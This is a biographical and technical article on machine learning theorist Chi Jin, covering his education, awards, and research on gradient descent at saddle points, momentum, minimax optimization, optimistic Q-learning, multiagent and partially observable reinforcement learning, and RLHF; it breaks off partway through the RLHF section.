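# Chi Jin: A Career from Optimization Theory to Reinforcement Learning and AI Reasoning

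## Education, posts and honors, with the ideas needed to follow the work

Chi Jin is a machine learning researcher and a tenured associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University. Since early 2026 he has been on sabbatical at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote out in full. Most of Jin's work is on its theory. He proves theorems about which learning methods work, how fast they are and how much data they need. More recently his group has also built language models that write mathematical proofs. On his homepage Jin describes his subject as "the decision-making aspects of machine learning."

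### Education and posts

Jin earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Peking University (2008 to 2012) and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley (2013 to 2019). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Chi Jin* lists his thesis as "Machine Learning: Why Do Simple Algorithms Work So Well?", a question he kept returning to afterwards.

His doctoral advisor was Michael I. Jordan, now professor emeritus at Berkeley and a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. According to *JORDAN Michael I*, a profile from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research center, a 2016 article in *Science* named Jordan the world's most influential computer scientist, based on rankings from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and in 2022 he became the first winner of the World Laureates Association Prize.

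Jin spent the fall of 2019 at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in the town of Princeton that is separate from the university. The institute's *Chi Jin* page gives the season without a year, but its *Annual Report 2019-20* lists him as a member for the first term of that academic year. He held the Shiing-Shen Chern membership in the School of Mathematics, which was running a special year on optimization, statistics and machine learning with eighteen members in each term. Sanjeev Arora, the Princeton computer scientist who headed the program, later became a co-author on the theorem-proving models. Rong Ge of Duke University, a member in the same term, had already written a paper with Jin on saddle points, which are explained below.

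Jin also joined the Princeton faculty in 2019, according to Princeton Engineering's *Three faculty members named Sloan Research Fellows* (2024). He skipped the postdoctoral work that many academics do between a doctorate and a professorship. He is in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and is an associated member of the computer science faculty. Princeton University's research profile, *Chi Jin*, also lists him as a member of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university research initiative, and as a former affiliate of the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning. The profile lists 83 publications, 5,638 citations and an h-index of 33, meaning that 33 of his publications have at least 33 citations each.

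The later dates come from Jin's own posts on the social network X. At the end of August 2024 he wrote that he was returning to Princeton after a summer at the London office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On October 2, 2025 he announced his promotion to associate professor with tenure, six years after he arrived at Princeton. Princeton Engineering's *Chi Jin* confirms the rank but does not mention tenure, so that detail comes only from his post. On January 28, 2026 he announced that he had started at OpenAI. He described the move as a sabbatical, and his homepage still lists Princeton as his employer.

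### Honors and grants

Jin lists the following honors on his homepage.

| Year | Honor | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Seed grant | Princeton AI Lab |
| 2024 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation |
| 2023 | CAREER Award | National Science Foundation (NSF), Division of Information and Intelligent Systems |
| 2023 | E. Lawrence Keyes, Jr./Emerson Electric Co. Faculty Advancement Award | Princeton School of Engineering and Applied Science (SEAS) |
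| 2022 | SEAS Innovation Award | Princeton School of Engineering and Applied Science |
| 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Commendation for Outstanding Teaching, twice each for the courses ECE 539 and ECE 524 | Princeton University |
| 2022 | Best paper, for "V-Learning" | Workshop "Gamification and Multiagent Solutions," International Conference on Learning Representations |
| 2018 | Best paper, for "Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?" | Workshop "Exploration in Reinforcement Learning," International Conference on Machine Learning |

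The NSF CAREER Award brought the most money, at least $400,000 over five years according to Princeton Engineering's *Seven engineering faculty members receive NSF CAREER awards* (2023). The award is the NSF's most prestigious for early-career faculty and supports people the agency expects to lead in both research and teaching. Jin's supported a project on the "foundations of reinforcement learning under partial observability," which means learning to act without seeing the whole situation.

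He had already won a smaller grant for the same problem in 2022, when the Project X Fund, a donor's gift for exploratory and risky research, supported his project "Demystifying partial observability in reinforcement learning." It was one of 20 innovation grants, worth more than $2 million in total, that the engineering school gave out that year (Sharlach, 2022, *Innovation funds support advances in bioengineering, machine learning and materials science*).

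Jin won a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science. It is worth less, $75,000 over two years, but holders can spend it flexibly. Fellow scientists nominate candidates, and the foundation chooses winners for their research record, creativity and promise as leaders in their field. More than 1,000 people compete for 126 places each year. The competition covers seven fields, from chemistry to economics, in the United States and Canada, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Five Princeton Professors Awarded Sloan Research Fellowships* (2024).

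The Keyes/Emerson award is internal to Princeton. Princeton Engineering's *Junior faculty awards recognize excellence in research and teaching* names six assistant professors who each received $50,000 in 2023. James Sturm, who chaired Jin's department, called him "a star in interdisciplinary research" and thought his record especially good for someone who had come straight from a doctorate. This praise is weak evidence of Jin's standing because it came from his own department's chair. The Sloan and CAREER awards are stronger evidence because he won both in national competitions.

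The two best-paper prizes are from workshops, smaller meetings that run alongside a main conference, so they carry less weight than a prize from the conference itself. The 2018 paper later appeared at that year's main NeurIPS conference, and the other appeared in the journal *Mathematics of Operations Research*. One of the teaching commendations was for ECE 524, Jin's graduate course on the foundations of reinforcement learning, whose lectures have been on YouTube since 2024.

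For the 2025 seed grant, Jin's homepage gives neither an amount nor a project.

### Ideas behind the work

Training a machine learning model is mostly a search for a low point of a function that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The function's inputs are the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. Gradient descent is an optimization method that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which a function falls fastest. It works like a hiker going down a mountain in thick fog, who can't see the valley but can feel which way the ground slopes, so she takes a step that way, feels again and takes another. If the steps are too small, progress is slow, and if they are too large, they can overshoot the low point and end up higher on the other side. The method remains practical with billions of parameters because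 it uses only the slope at the current point, but this also means it has no information about the rest of the function.

Suppose the fog leads the hiker onto a mountain pass, which is the lowest point on the ridge between two peaks and the highest point on the road between two valleys. The ground at its center is level. Mathematicians call such a place a saddle point. The slope there is zero, but the function still falls in some direction, so the point is not a minimum. A hiker who goes by slope alone has no reason to leave, and even near the center the slope is so faint that she barely moves. Saddle points look more worrying with a million parameters than with two, because one falling direction is enough to make a level spot a saddle instead of a minimum. A central question of Jin's Berkeley years was whether gradient descent gets stuck at saddle points, and for how long.

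Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning to act by trial and error from rewards. A driver new to a city learns her route to work this way. Nobody tells her at each junction whether she turned correctly, so she has to judge her choices by how long the whole trip took. If it took too long, she may have made the wrong turn twenty minutes before she arrived.

The standard model of RL is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. For the driver, the state is her junction and the traffic around the city, the action is the turn she takes, and the reward is higher when she loses less time. The next state is partly chance, since a light may turn red or a truck may block the lane. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so how she reached the junction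 doesn't matter. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward on average. Real drivers can't see the traffic three streets away, which makes the problem harder because they have to infer the state from what they have seen so far. This limitation is called partial observability, and it is the subject of Jin's CAREER award and his 2022 innovation grant.

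Sample complexity is the amount of data or number of trials that a method needs to reach a given accuracy. For the driver, it is the number of trips she needs before her route is nearly as good as the best one. A simpler example is a commuter who times his wait for the bus each morning to estimate the average. A handful of mornings gives a rough figure, but each halving of the typical error takes about four times as many mornings. In RL, the count also depends on how many states and actions there are and on how well the learner chooses what to try, because a driver who never leaves the main road gathers no data about the side streets. Much of RL theory consists of proofs that some method needs at most a certain number of trials, and proofs that no method can succeed with fewer than some other number. When the two numbers are close, theorists call the method near-optimal.

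Regret is the total reward a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Sample complexity counts the trials but doesn't measure this loss. For example, a visitor might eat out on thirty evenings in a town with four restaurants, which he would rate 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 if he knew them all. If he tries each one once and then stays with the best, he loses 3, 2 and 1 points at the three worse restaurants, so his regret is 6. If he starts at the restaurant worth 6 and never tries another, he loses 2 points every evening, so his regret is 60. Trying too much also increases regret, since he loses more points each time he returns to a worse restaurant. But real restaurants have off nights, so a single dinner may mislead him. A good learning method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of evenings, so the average loss per evening shrinks toward zero.

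All of this assumes that there is a reward to measure, but many tasks have no obvious one. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-written letter, though people can often say which of two is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system using people's comparisons of its outputs. In the usual form of RLHF for language models, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to these choices so that it predicts a score for any answer, and then use RL to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The main weakness is that a comparison shows which answer someone preferred, but not by how much or why, and the person may have been wrong.

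Mathematics offers a stricter kind of feedback. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, even if it took an hour to solve or the solver guessed. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, makes mathematical proofs checkable in a similar way by having a computer verify every step. A proof in ordinary English may contain a plausible but false step, and it can take an expert to notice it. In Lean, that step produces an error. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Yong Lin, Shange Tang and colleagues, including Jin, trained language models to repair their own proofs using Lean's error messages. Writing proofs in Lean takes more work, because the writer has to spell out details that a textbook would skip. Lean also doesn't check whether the statement being proved matches the original problem, so a mistranslation can lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

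Researchers usually score such systems by pass@k, the share of problems a system solves at least once in k attempts. A system with a 5 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has about an 81 percent chance of proving it at least once in 32 attempts. Allowing many attempts is reasonable for proofs in Lean, since the computer can automatically reject the failed ones, but two scores are comparable only if k is the same.

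## Berkeley, 2013 to 2019: why simple algorithms work

The large machine learning models of the 2010s were complicated, but the methods that trained them were simple and old. Gradient descent dates from the 1840s and its random variant from the 1950s, as Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) note in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning*, Jin tried to explain why such methods do so well on problems where classical theory promised little. He split the puzzle into four questions:

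- Can gradient descent escape saddle points efficiently?
- Does momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, make it provably faster?
- When one player minimizes a function and another maximizes it, what should count as a local solution?
- Can Q-learning, a classic RL method, learn from a reasonable amount of data?

His general answer was that the standard methods can fail badly in the worst case, but simple changes prevent these failures. Jordan co-authored the main papers behind all four answers, though not the 2015 paper that began the work on saddle points. In early 2019 Jin gave talks with the same title as his thesis at the University of Chicago and the University of Pennsylvania. The announcements, UChicago CS's *Machine Learning* (2019) and the Warren Center's *CIS Colloquium Series* (2019), mention only saddle points and Q-learning.

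### Escaping saddle points

Classical theory dealt mostly with convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any point with zero slope is a lowest point. The functions minimized in training neural networks are not convex, so a point with zero slope may instead be a saddle point. Telling a saddle point from a minimum requires the curvature as well as the slope. The curvature is given by the Hessian, the matrix of the function's second derivatives. Each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along one direction, positive where the function bends upward and negative where it bends downward. But a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too many to compute at every step, so gradient descent uses only the slope.

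Jin wrote his first paper on the problem, *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge et al., 2015), with Rong Ge, Furong Huang and Yang Yuan. They studied functions on which every saddle point has some direction of strictly negative curvature, a property they named "strict saddle." They proved that gradient descent with random noise added to every step comes close to a local minimum, a point at least as low as everything near it. The number of steps required is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their main application was tensor decomposition, which splits a multidimensional array of numbers into simple components. The components can come in any order and with either sign, so ten of them have about 3.7 billion equally good arrangements, and this symmetry also creates huge numbers of saddle points. However, their bound on the number of steps grew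 at least as fast as d⁴, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, d⁴ is 10²⁴.

Two years later Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, replaced d⁴ with a power of the logarithm of d. The other authors were Praneeth Netrapalli of Microsoft Research India, Sham Kakade of the University of Washington, and Jordan. Their target was an ε-second-order stationary point, a point x that satisfies two conditions:

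‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and λₘᵢₙ(∇²f(x)) ≥ −√(ρε)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, or slope, λₘᵢₙ(∇²f(x)) is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the constant ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change. Saddle points can meet the slope condition, so the curvature condition excludes any point where the function still bends noticeably downward. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the downward curvature can be at most 0.01. If every saddle point is strict and ε is zero, only local minima satisfy both conditions.

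Their method, perturbed gradient descent, works as follows:

1. While the slope is large, take ordinary gradient steps of a fixed size.
2. When the slope becomes small, and the last nudge was long enough ago, record the current point and jump to a random point in a tiny ball around it.
3. Take ordinary gradient steps again for a set number of rounds.
4. If the function has barely fallen by then, stop and return the recorded point. Otherwise carry on.

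The function f(x, y) = x² − y² has a saddle point at (0, 0). Its gradient is (2x, −2y), so each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. A run that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 converges to the saddle point because y stays at zero. If y starts at 0.001 instead, it grows by 20 percent a step and reaches 1 in about 38 steps. Starting y at a value a thousand times smaller adds only about 38 more steps.

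Because the waiting time grows only logarithmically, the number of parameters matters little. A random nudge in d dimensions typically puts about 1/√d of its length into any one direction. With a million parameters, the single direction that leads down gets about a thousandth of the nudge, which adds 38 steps in the example.

The curvature of most functions varies from place to place, so the harder part of the proof was showing that unlucky nudges are rare. Inside the tiny ball is a "stuck region" of starting points from which gradient descent doesn't escape the saddle point in time. For x² − y², this region is a straight band around the line y = 0. In general it is a warped pancake whose exact shape nobody can write down, and approximating it by a flat disk gives a poor bound. Jin and colleagues instead compared two runs whose starting points differ only along the direction of most negative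 curvature. The gap between the runs grows exponentially, so they can't both stay near the saddle point. If the starting points are at least δr/(2√d) apart, where r is the ball's radius and δ is the accepted chance of failure, at least one run escapes. Any line through the ball in that direction therefore meets the stuck region only within an interval of length δr/√d, so the region fills only a small fraction of the ball, even in a million dimensions.

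The bound on the total number of steps comes from how much the function falls per step. Each successful escape lowers the function by roughly √(ε³/ρ) and takes roughly ℓ/√(ρε) steps, where ℓ limits how fast the gradient can change. The average fall is therefore about ε²/ℓ per step, and steps where the slope is steep lower the function by at least as much. Since the function can't fall below its minimum f*, a run from x₀ ends after about ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps, times a factor of order log⁴ d. Ordinary gradient descent has the same 1/ε² bound for reaching a point with small slope, but that point may be a saddle point. The guarantee against saddle points therefore adds only the logarithmic factor. For a million parameters, log⁴ d is about 36,000, which is still large but replaces a factor of 10²⁴.

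The nudges might still have been unnecessary. Jason Lee and colleagues had proved in 2016 that plain gradient descent from a random start eventually avoids strict saddle points, but they did not show how long this takes. Lee then joined Jin, Jordan and others to study the time in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du et al., 2017). They built a smooth function on which each run passes d saddle points in turn. In the example above, x shrinks to about 0.0002 during the 38 steps that y needs to grow. If x is the way out of the next saddle point, the run arrives with almost no push in that direction and takes longer to escape than before, and the delays multiply. With the constants in their proof, gradient descent needs more than 3.7 to the power d − 1 steps, which is over 135,000 for ten saddle points and about 69 billion for twenty. Perturbed gradient descent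 gets a fresh nudge at each saddle point, so every escape takes about the same time.

Their function is artificial, though, and its minima lie outside the region where the runs start. Du and colleagues left open whether the slowdown persists when a minimum lies inside that region. They also noted that plain gradient descent does well on some functions with special structure.

Most developers of neural networks use stochastic gradient descent, which is noisy because it estimates the slope from a random sample of the data. The 2015 proof covers this noise only if it has some strength in every direction. In their 2019 paper, Jin and colleagues also added an explicit perturbation to the stochastic method. They proved a bound of about 1/ε⁴ steps when the sampled gradients vary smoothly, and d/ε⁴ when they don't. Other methods had faster rates in the smooth case. One group reached 1/ε^3.5 at about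 the same time by averaging the last few points of a run, and more elaborate methods with nested loops had already reached 1/ε³.

These theorems do not directly explain the success of deep learning. They assume that slope and curvature change smoothly, while many neural networks have kinks where the slope jumps. They also guarantee only that the algorithm reaches a local minimum, which may be a poor one. For some problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, mathematicians have proved that every local minimum is as good as the best. For deep networks in general, the evidence that local minima are good enough is mostly experimental.

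### Momentum and two-player problems

Momentum methods imitate a ball that keeps some of its speed as it rolls downhill. Yurii Nesterov showed in 1983 that momentum cuts the number of steps for convex functions from about 1/ε to 1/√ε. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proved in *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* (2017) that it also helps on nonconvex functions. Their version finds an ε-second-order stationary point in about 1/ε^(7/4) steps instead of 1/ε². At ε = 0.0001, ignoring the other factors, that is 10 million steps instead of 100 million.

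The proof was difficult because a rolling ball sometimes goes uphill, so the function's value no longer measures progress. Jin and his co-authors instead used a quantity from physics, the total energy f(x) + ‖v‖²/(2η), where v is the last movement and η is the step size. The first term corresponds to height and the second to speed. Friction makes this energy fall steadily in continuous time, but with discrete steps it can rise where the function bends sharply downward. They added a safeguard for those places. The method resets the momentum to zero if it is large, and otherwise tries a short move both forward and backward and keeps the lower point. They believed the 7/4 rate was close to the best possible for methods that use only gradients, but they had no proof, and they did not know whether the safeguard was necessary.

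The question about two players arises in systems such as generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. One player chooses x to make f(x, y) small, and the other chooses y to make it large. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player gains from a small move while the other stands still. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, objected that in these systems the players move in order, and the second player sees the first player's choice. They proposed the local minimax point. At such a point (x*, y*), every nearby x and y satisfy

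f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max f(x, y′)

where the maximum is over replies y′ near y*. The distance allowed for the reply can differ from the distance allowed for x, but it has to shrink to zero along with it.

The definitions give different results at (0, 0) for f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². If y stays at 0, the first player can lower f to −x² by moving to x, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. But the second player can respond with y = 5x/2, which raises the value to 21x²/4. The first player then does best to stay at 0, so the point is local minimax.

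The definition also helped explain where gradient descent ascent, the usual method for such problems, can settle. The method moves x down the slope and y up it. As y's steps become infinitely large relative to x's, the points where it can settle stably are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. At any fixed ratio, the two sets can differ. The method may also circle forever, and some functions have no local minimax point. Yurii Evtushenko had proposed a similar idea in 1974, but his version depended on more than the immediate neighborhood of the point.

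### Q-learning with a bonus for the unknown

With his fourth question, Jin moved from optimization into RL. Q-learning keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each pair of state and action. The Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. The method is "model-free" because it never estimates the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A model-based method does estimate them. For each step of a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions, it has to store 10 million probabilities, while Q-learning stores 10,000 values. Researchers suspected that because model-free methods store less, they need more data.

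They can need far more with the usual way of exploring, ε-greedy, in which the learner mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. For example, in a 40-step task with two actions at each step, the learner might get no reward unless it chooses correctly at each of the first 20 steps. If its Q-values all start at zero, they stay at zero until it happens to get the whole sequence right, which has a chance of about one in a million per attempt.

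Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, solved this problem with optimism. Jin and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu contributed equally to the paper, which later won the ICML workshop prize, and the other authors were Sébastien Bubeck and Jordan. They considered tasks that repeat in episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Every Q-value starts at H, the highest total possible, and the learner always takes the action with the highest Q-value. After action a in state s leads to reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

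Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + V(s′) + b]

V(s′) is the highest current Q-value in the next state, capped at H. The learner keeps a separate table for each step of the episode. The bonus b is proportional to √(H³/t), up to a logarithmic factor, where t counts how often the learner has tried that action in that state at that step, so four times as many tries halve the bonus. With high probability, the bonuses keep every estimated Q-value at or above its true value. The action that looks best is therefore either good or overestimated, and trying an overestimated action brings its estimate down.

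The learning rate α = (H + 1)/(H + t) matters as much as the bonus. Early updates rely on poor estimates of future reward, and a plain average, with α = 1/t, would weight them the same as later ones. The chosen α puts nearly all the weight on roughly the last 1/H of the visits. It also limits how errors build up, because each step of an episode multiplies them by at most 1 + 1/H, or less than 2.72 over H steps.

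The table gives the resulting regret bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and T total steps across all episodes.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, started at zero | exponential in H in the worst case |
| Optimistic Q-learning, simple bonus | √(H⁴SAT) |
| Optimistic Q-learning, bonus based on observed variance | √(H³SAT) for large T |
| Best model-based methods | √(H²SAT) |
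| Lower bound for any method | √(H²SAT) |

Because regret grows with √T, four times as many steps double it, and the average loss per step halves. With episodes of 100 steps, the simple bonus gives a bound 100 times the lower bound, and the variance-based bonus gives one whose main term is 10 times the lower bound. The better bound also has a second term, √(H⁹S³A³), which is larger than the main one until T is very large, about a trillion steps for 10 steps per episode, 100 states and 10 actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues didn't know whether this term was real or a by-product of their proof.

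The answer to the thesis question is therefore yes, for a modified version of Q-learning. This result explains practice less well than the saddle-point result does, because stochastic gradient descent already contains noise, while ε-greedy Q-learning has no exploration bonus. The theorem is better read as a reason to explore differently than as an explanation of why existing systems worked.

### Too many states for a table

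All these regret bounds grow with the number of states, and the lower bound means that no method can avoid this without further assumptions. A video game has far more possible screens than a learner could ever visit. In July 2019 Jin, Zhuoran Yang, Zhaoran Wang and Jordan gave a method for problems with additional structure. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the linear MDP, in which a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), describes each pair of state and action. Both the rewards and the odds of each next state are linear in these numbers:

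P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ and r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The learner is given φ but not μ or θ. In the easiest case to picture, the entries of φ are proportions that add up to 1, so every situation is a blend of d basic ones, each with its own reward and its own probabilities for what comes next. Because rewards and transition probabilities are linear in φ, the Q-values of every policy are too, so the learner needs only d weights for each step of the episode instead of a table.

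Their algorithm is least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB). Before each episode it works backward from the last step to the first, fitting the d weights at each step by regression on all past data. The regression target is the observed reward plus the best estimated value of the next state. The algorithm then adds a bonus that is large where past data contain little information about a combination of features, and caps the result at H. During the episode the learner takes the action with the highest estimate. The bonus again falls as one over the square root of the number of observations, except that data from one state now count toward others with similar features.

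The regret is about √(d³H³T), with no dependence on the number of states or actions, though the computing time still grows with the number of actions. An earlier method by Nan Jiang and colleagues also needed little data in this setting, but it could take impractically long to run. Lin Yang and Mengdi Wang developed an efficient method that relied on a simulator, which lets the learner try any action in any state. At about the same time as Jin's group, they also produced a method that didn't need a simulator but required an additional assumption about the transitions.

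Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, later modified the algorithm to reach the best possible regret up to logarithmic factors. Two other groups pointed out an error in the original proof, and the corrected version uses a fix from one of them. LSVI-UCB is a poor choice for small problems. A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA, so its regret bound under LSVI-UCB becomes √(S³A³H³T), much worse than that of optimistic Q-learning.

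The linear assumption is strong. If the true probabilities differ from a linear model by up to ζ, the regret bound gains a term of about ζdHT, which grows in proportion to T. With ζ = 0.001 and d and H both 10, the bound allows a persistent loss of about 0.1 per step, where the maximum reward per step is 1. The theorem also requires someone to supply good features in advance, so it doesn't cover how deep networks learn their own. Both RL papers assume a single learner that sees the complete state, a restriction that Jin dropped in much of his work at Princeton.

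## Princeton, 2019 to 2024: learning with other agents, hidden information and human preferences

At Princeton, Jin extended RL theory to learners that share an environment with other learners, see only part of it, or rely on people's preferences instead of rewards. He kept using a method from his Berkeley papers called optimism, in which a learner treats whatever it hasn't tried enough as promising.

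### Learning alongside other agents

The standard model of several learners is the Markov game, an MDP in which all players act at the same time. The next state depends on everyone's actions, and each player has her own reward. If a method such as Q-learning treats every combination of actions as a single joint action, its Q-table needs an entry for each joint action in every state, and the data requirement grows at least in proportion. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and ten such agents have 10 billion. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) called this growth the curse of multiagents.

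In V-learning, each agent learns alone. For each state and step of the episode, it stores one value V(s), an estimate of its future reward, and a set of probabilities for its own actions. After receiving reward r and moving to state s′, it makes the update

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [r + V(s′) + b]

The learning rate α is the same as in optimistic Q-learning, and b is again a bonus that shrinks with experience. V(s) doesn't indicate which action is best, so the agent chooses actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm. Such an algorithm picks repeatedly from a fixed list of actions, receives only the result of the one it picked, and does well even if the results change arbitrarily from round to round. V-learning needs this because the other agents are learning too, so an action that worked earlier may stop working. An agent doesn't need to know what the others did, or even how many there are.

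Jin and colleagues proved that agents learning this way reach an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomize independently. In a correlated equilibrium, they can coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no player gains by disobeying her part of the signal after seeing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to satisfy, because each player must decide whether to ignore the signal before seeing it.

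| Game | Equilibrium | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, one's gain is the other's loss | Nash | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Any number of players | Coarse correlated | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Any number of players | Correlated | H⁵SA²/ε² |

These bounds omit logarithmic factors. A is the largest number of actions that any one player has, and ε is the most that a player could still gain by deviating. For five agents with ten actions each, A is 10, whereas the best earlier bound for many players contained the number of combinations of actions, 100,000. The two simpler guarantees grow faster with episode length than the lower bound of H³SA/ε², and are about 100 times above it when episodes have 10 steps. Two other groups independently proved similar results at about the same time, with bounds larger by a factor of H.

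The equilibrium is a mixture of the policies the agents used during training, and it may differ from their final policies. To play a correlated equilibrium, the agents have to share a random seed beforehand so that they all draw on the same past episodes. They don't need to communicate during training.

The table omits Nash equilibrium for games with many players because finding one is PPAD-complete, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm to exist. Jin later argued that equilibrium may be the wrong goal in such games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash policy is safe against any opponent. With three players it may not be, as *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a voting game. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains anything. Otherwise the two in the majority gain 1/2 each and the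 third player loses 1. Everyone playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone playing 1. A learner that has settled on 0 loses every round against two opponents who play 1. Practice against copies of itself doesn't help, because that can't show it which convention the opponents follow.

In the paper, Ge, Jin and their co-authors proposed a more modest goal for symmetric games, an equal share of the total payoff. Even this can be impossible if the opponents use different strategies or adapt too freely. When they all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough, a learner can secure an equal share by studying their play. Ge and his co-authors argued that large gaming platforms fit these conditions. In September 2024 Jin shared a talk he had given on the same theme at EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

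### Acting on partial information

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the learner sees only observations whose probabilities depend on a hidden state. A good policy may need the whole history of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a combination lock to show why the general problem is intractable. The learner starts in a "good" state, and one wrong move sends it to a "bad" state for the rest of the episode. Good and bad states look identical until the end, when only the good one gives a reward. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 10 billion sequences, and the learner can do little better than try them one by one. Optimism let Q-learning solve a similar task, but there the learner could see which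 state it had reached.

The "weakly revealing" condition rules out such locks. It requires any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common to produce observably different results. More exactly, let 𝕆 be the matrix of observation probabilities, with one column for each of the S hidden states. At every step, its S-th largest singular value must be at least some positive number c:

σ_S(𝕆) ≥ c

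Suppose a test comes back positive for 60 percent of sick people and 40 percent of healthy people. The matrix has singular values 1 and 0.2, so c can be 0.2. The condition is called weak because one result reveals little about one patient, though the two groups produce clearly different results over many tests. If the test were positive half the time for both groups, the smaller singular value would be 0 and the condition would fail.

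For weakly revealing problems, Liu and colleagues proved that a method called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE) needs only a polynomial number of episodes. It repeats these steps:

1. Among all models of the environment that are still plausible, find the one whose best policy promises the highest reward.
2. Follow that policy for an episode and record the actions and observations.
3. Compute how probable each model makes all the recorded data. Keep the models whose log-likelihood, the logarithm of this probability, is within a fixed margin of the best.

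The margin is wide enough that the true model almost certainly stays in the set. As in optimistic Q-learning, the chosen policy is therefore either nearly optimal or overrated. Following an overrated policy produces data that eventually rule out the model used to rate it.

OMLE's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K, the best possible rate. An earlier method by Jin, Sham Kakade, Akshay Krishnamurthy and Qinghua Liu had a regret bound that grew as K^(2/3), and it required at least as many possible observations as hidden states. OMLE also handles problems with more states than observations, such as a building where many corridors look alike, provided that the states can be distinguished from a few consecutive observations. If this takes m observations, the amount of data needed grows roughly as Aᵐ, and Liu and colleagues proved that some exponential growth in m is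 unavoidable. This version of OMLE also takes random actions to gather data, so it finds a good policy but doesn't keep regret equally low while learning.

These bounds still grew with the number of possible observations, which made them useless for a sensor that can return any real number. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) removed this dependence and extended the method to predictive state representations, which describe a system by the probabilities of future observations instead of hidden states. Some of these systems are intractable, so the theorem needs a condition that plays the same role as weak revealing. A further condition, SAIL, covers both partially observed problems and many fully observed ones.

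For fully observed problems, Jin, Qinghua Liu and Sobhan Miryoosefi had already proposed a broad measure of difficulty in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021). The measure roughly counts how often a learner's value estimates can fail in a new way, and it is small for the two most general families of problems that theorists then knew how to learn. Their algorithm, GOLF, keeps the value functions that fit the data and acts on the most optimistic one. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) applied the Bellman eluder dimension to learning from preferences.

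OMLE saves data but not computing time. Its first step searches over every plausible model, and a straightforward implementation takes exponential time. Even planning in a single POMDP with known probabilities is PSPACE-complete, so it is believed to be intractable in general. The theorems therefore show that the data contain enough information to learn from, but leave open how to extract it in practice.

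### Learning from human preferences

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, found that in many settings learning from comparisons doesn't need much more data than learning from rewards, even though comparisons carry less information. They converted preference problems into problems that existing RL methods could already solve, rather than designing a new theory for preferences.

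#### When a hidden reward explains the preferences

Suppose first that people's choices reflect a reward r* that the learner can't see. A trajectory τ is the record of one episode, and raters prefer τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

Pr(τ₁ beats τ₂) = σ(r*(τ₁) − r*(τ₂))

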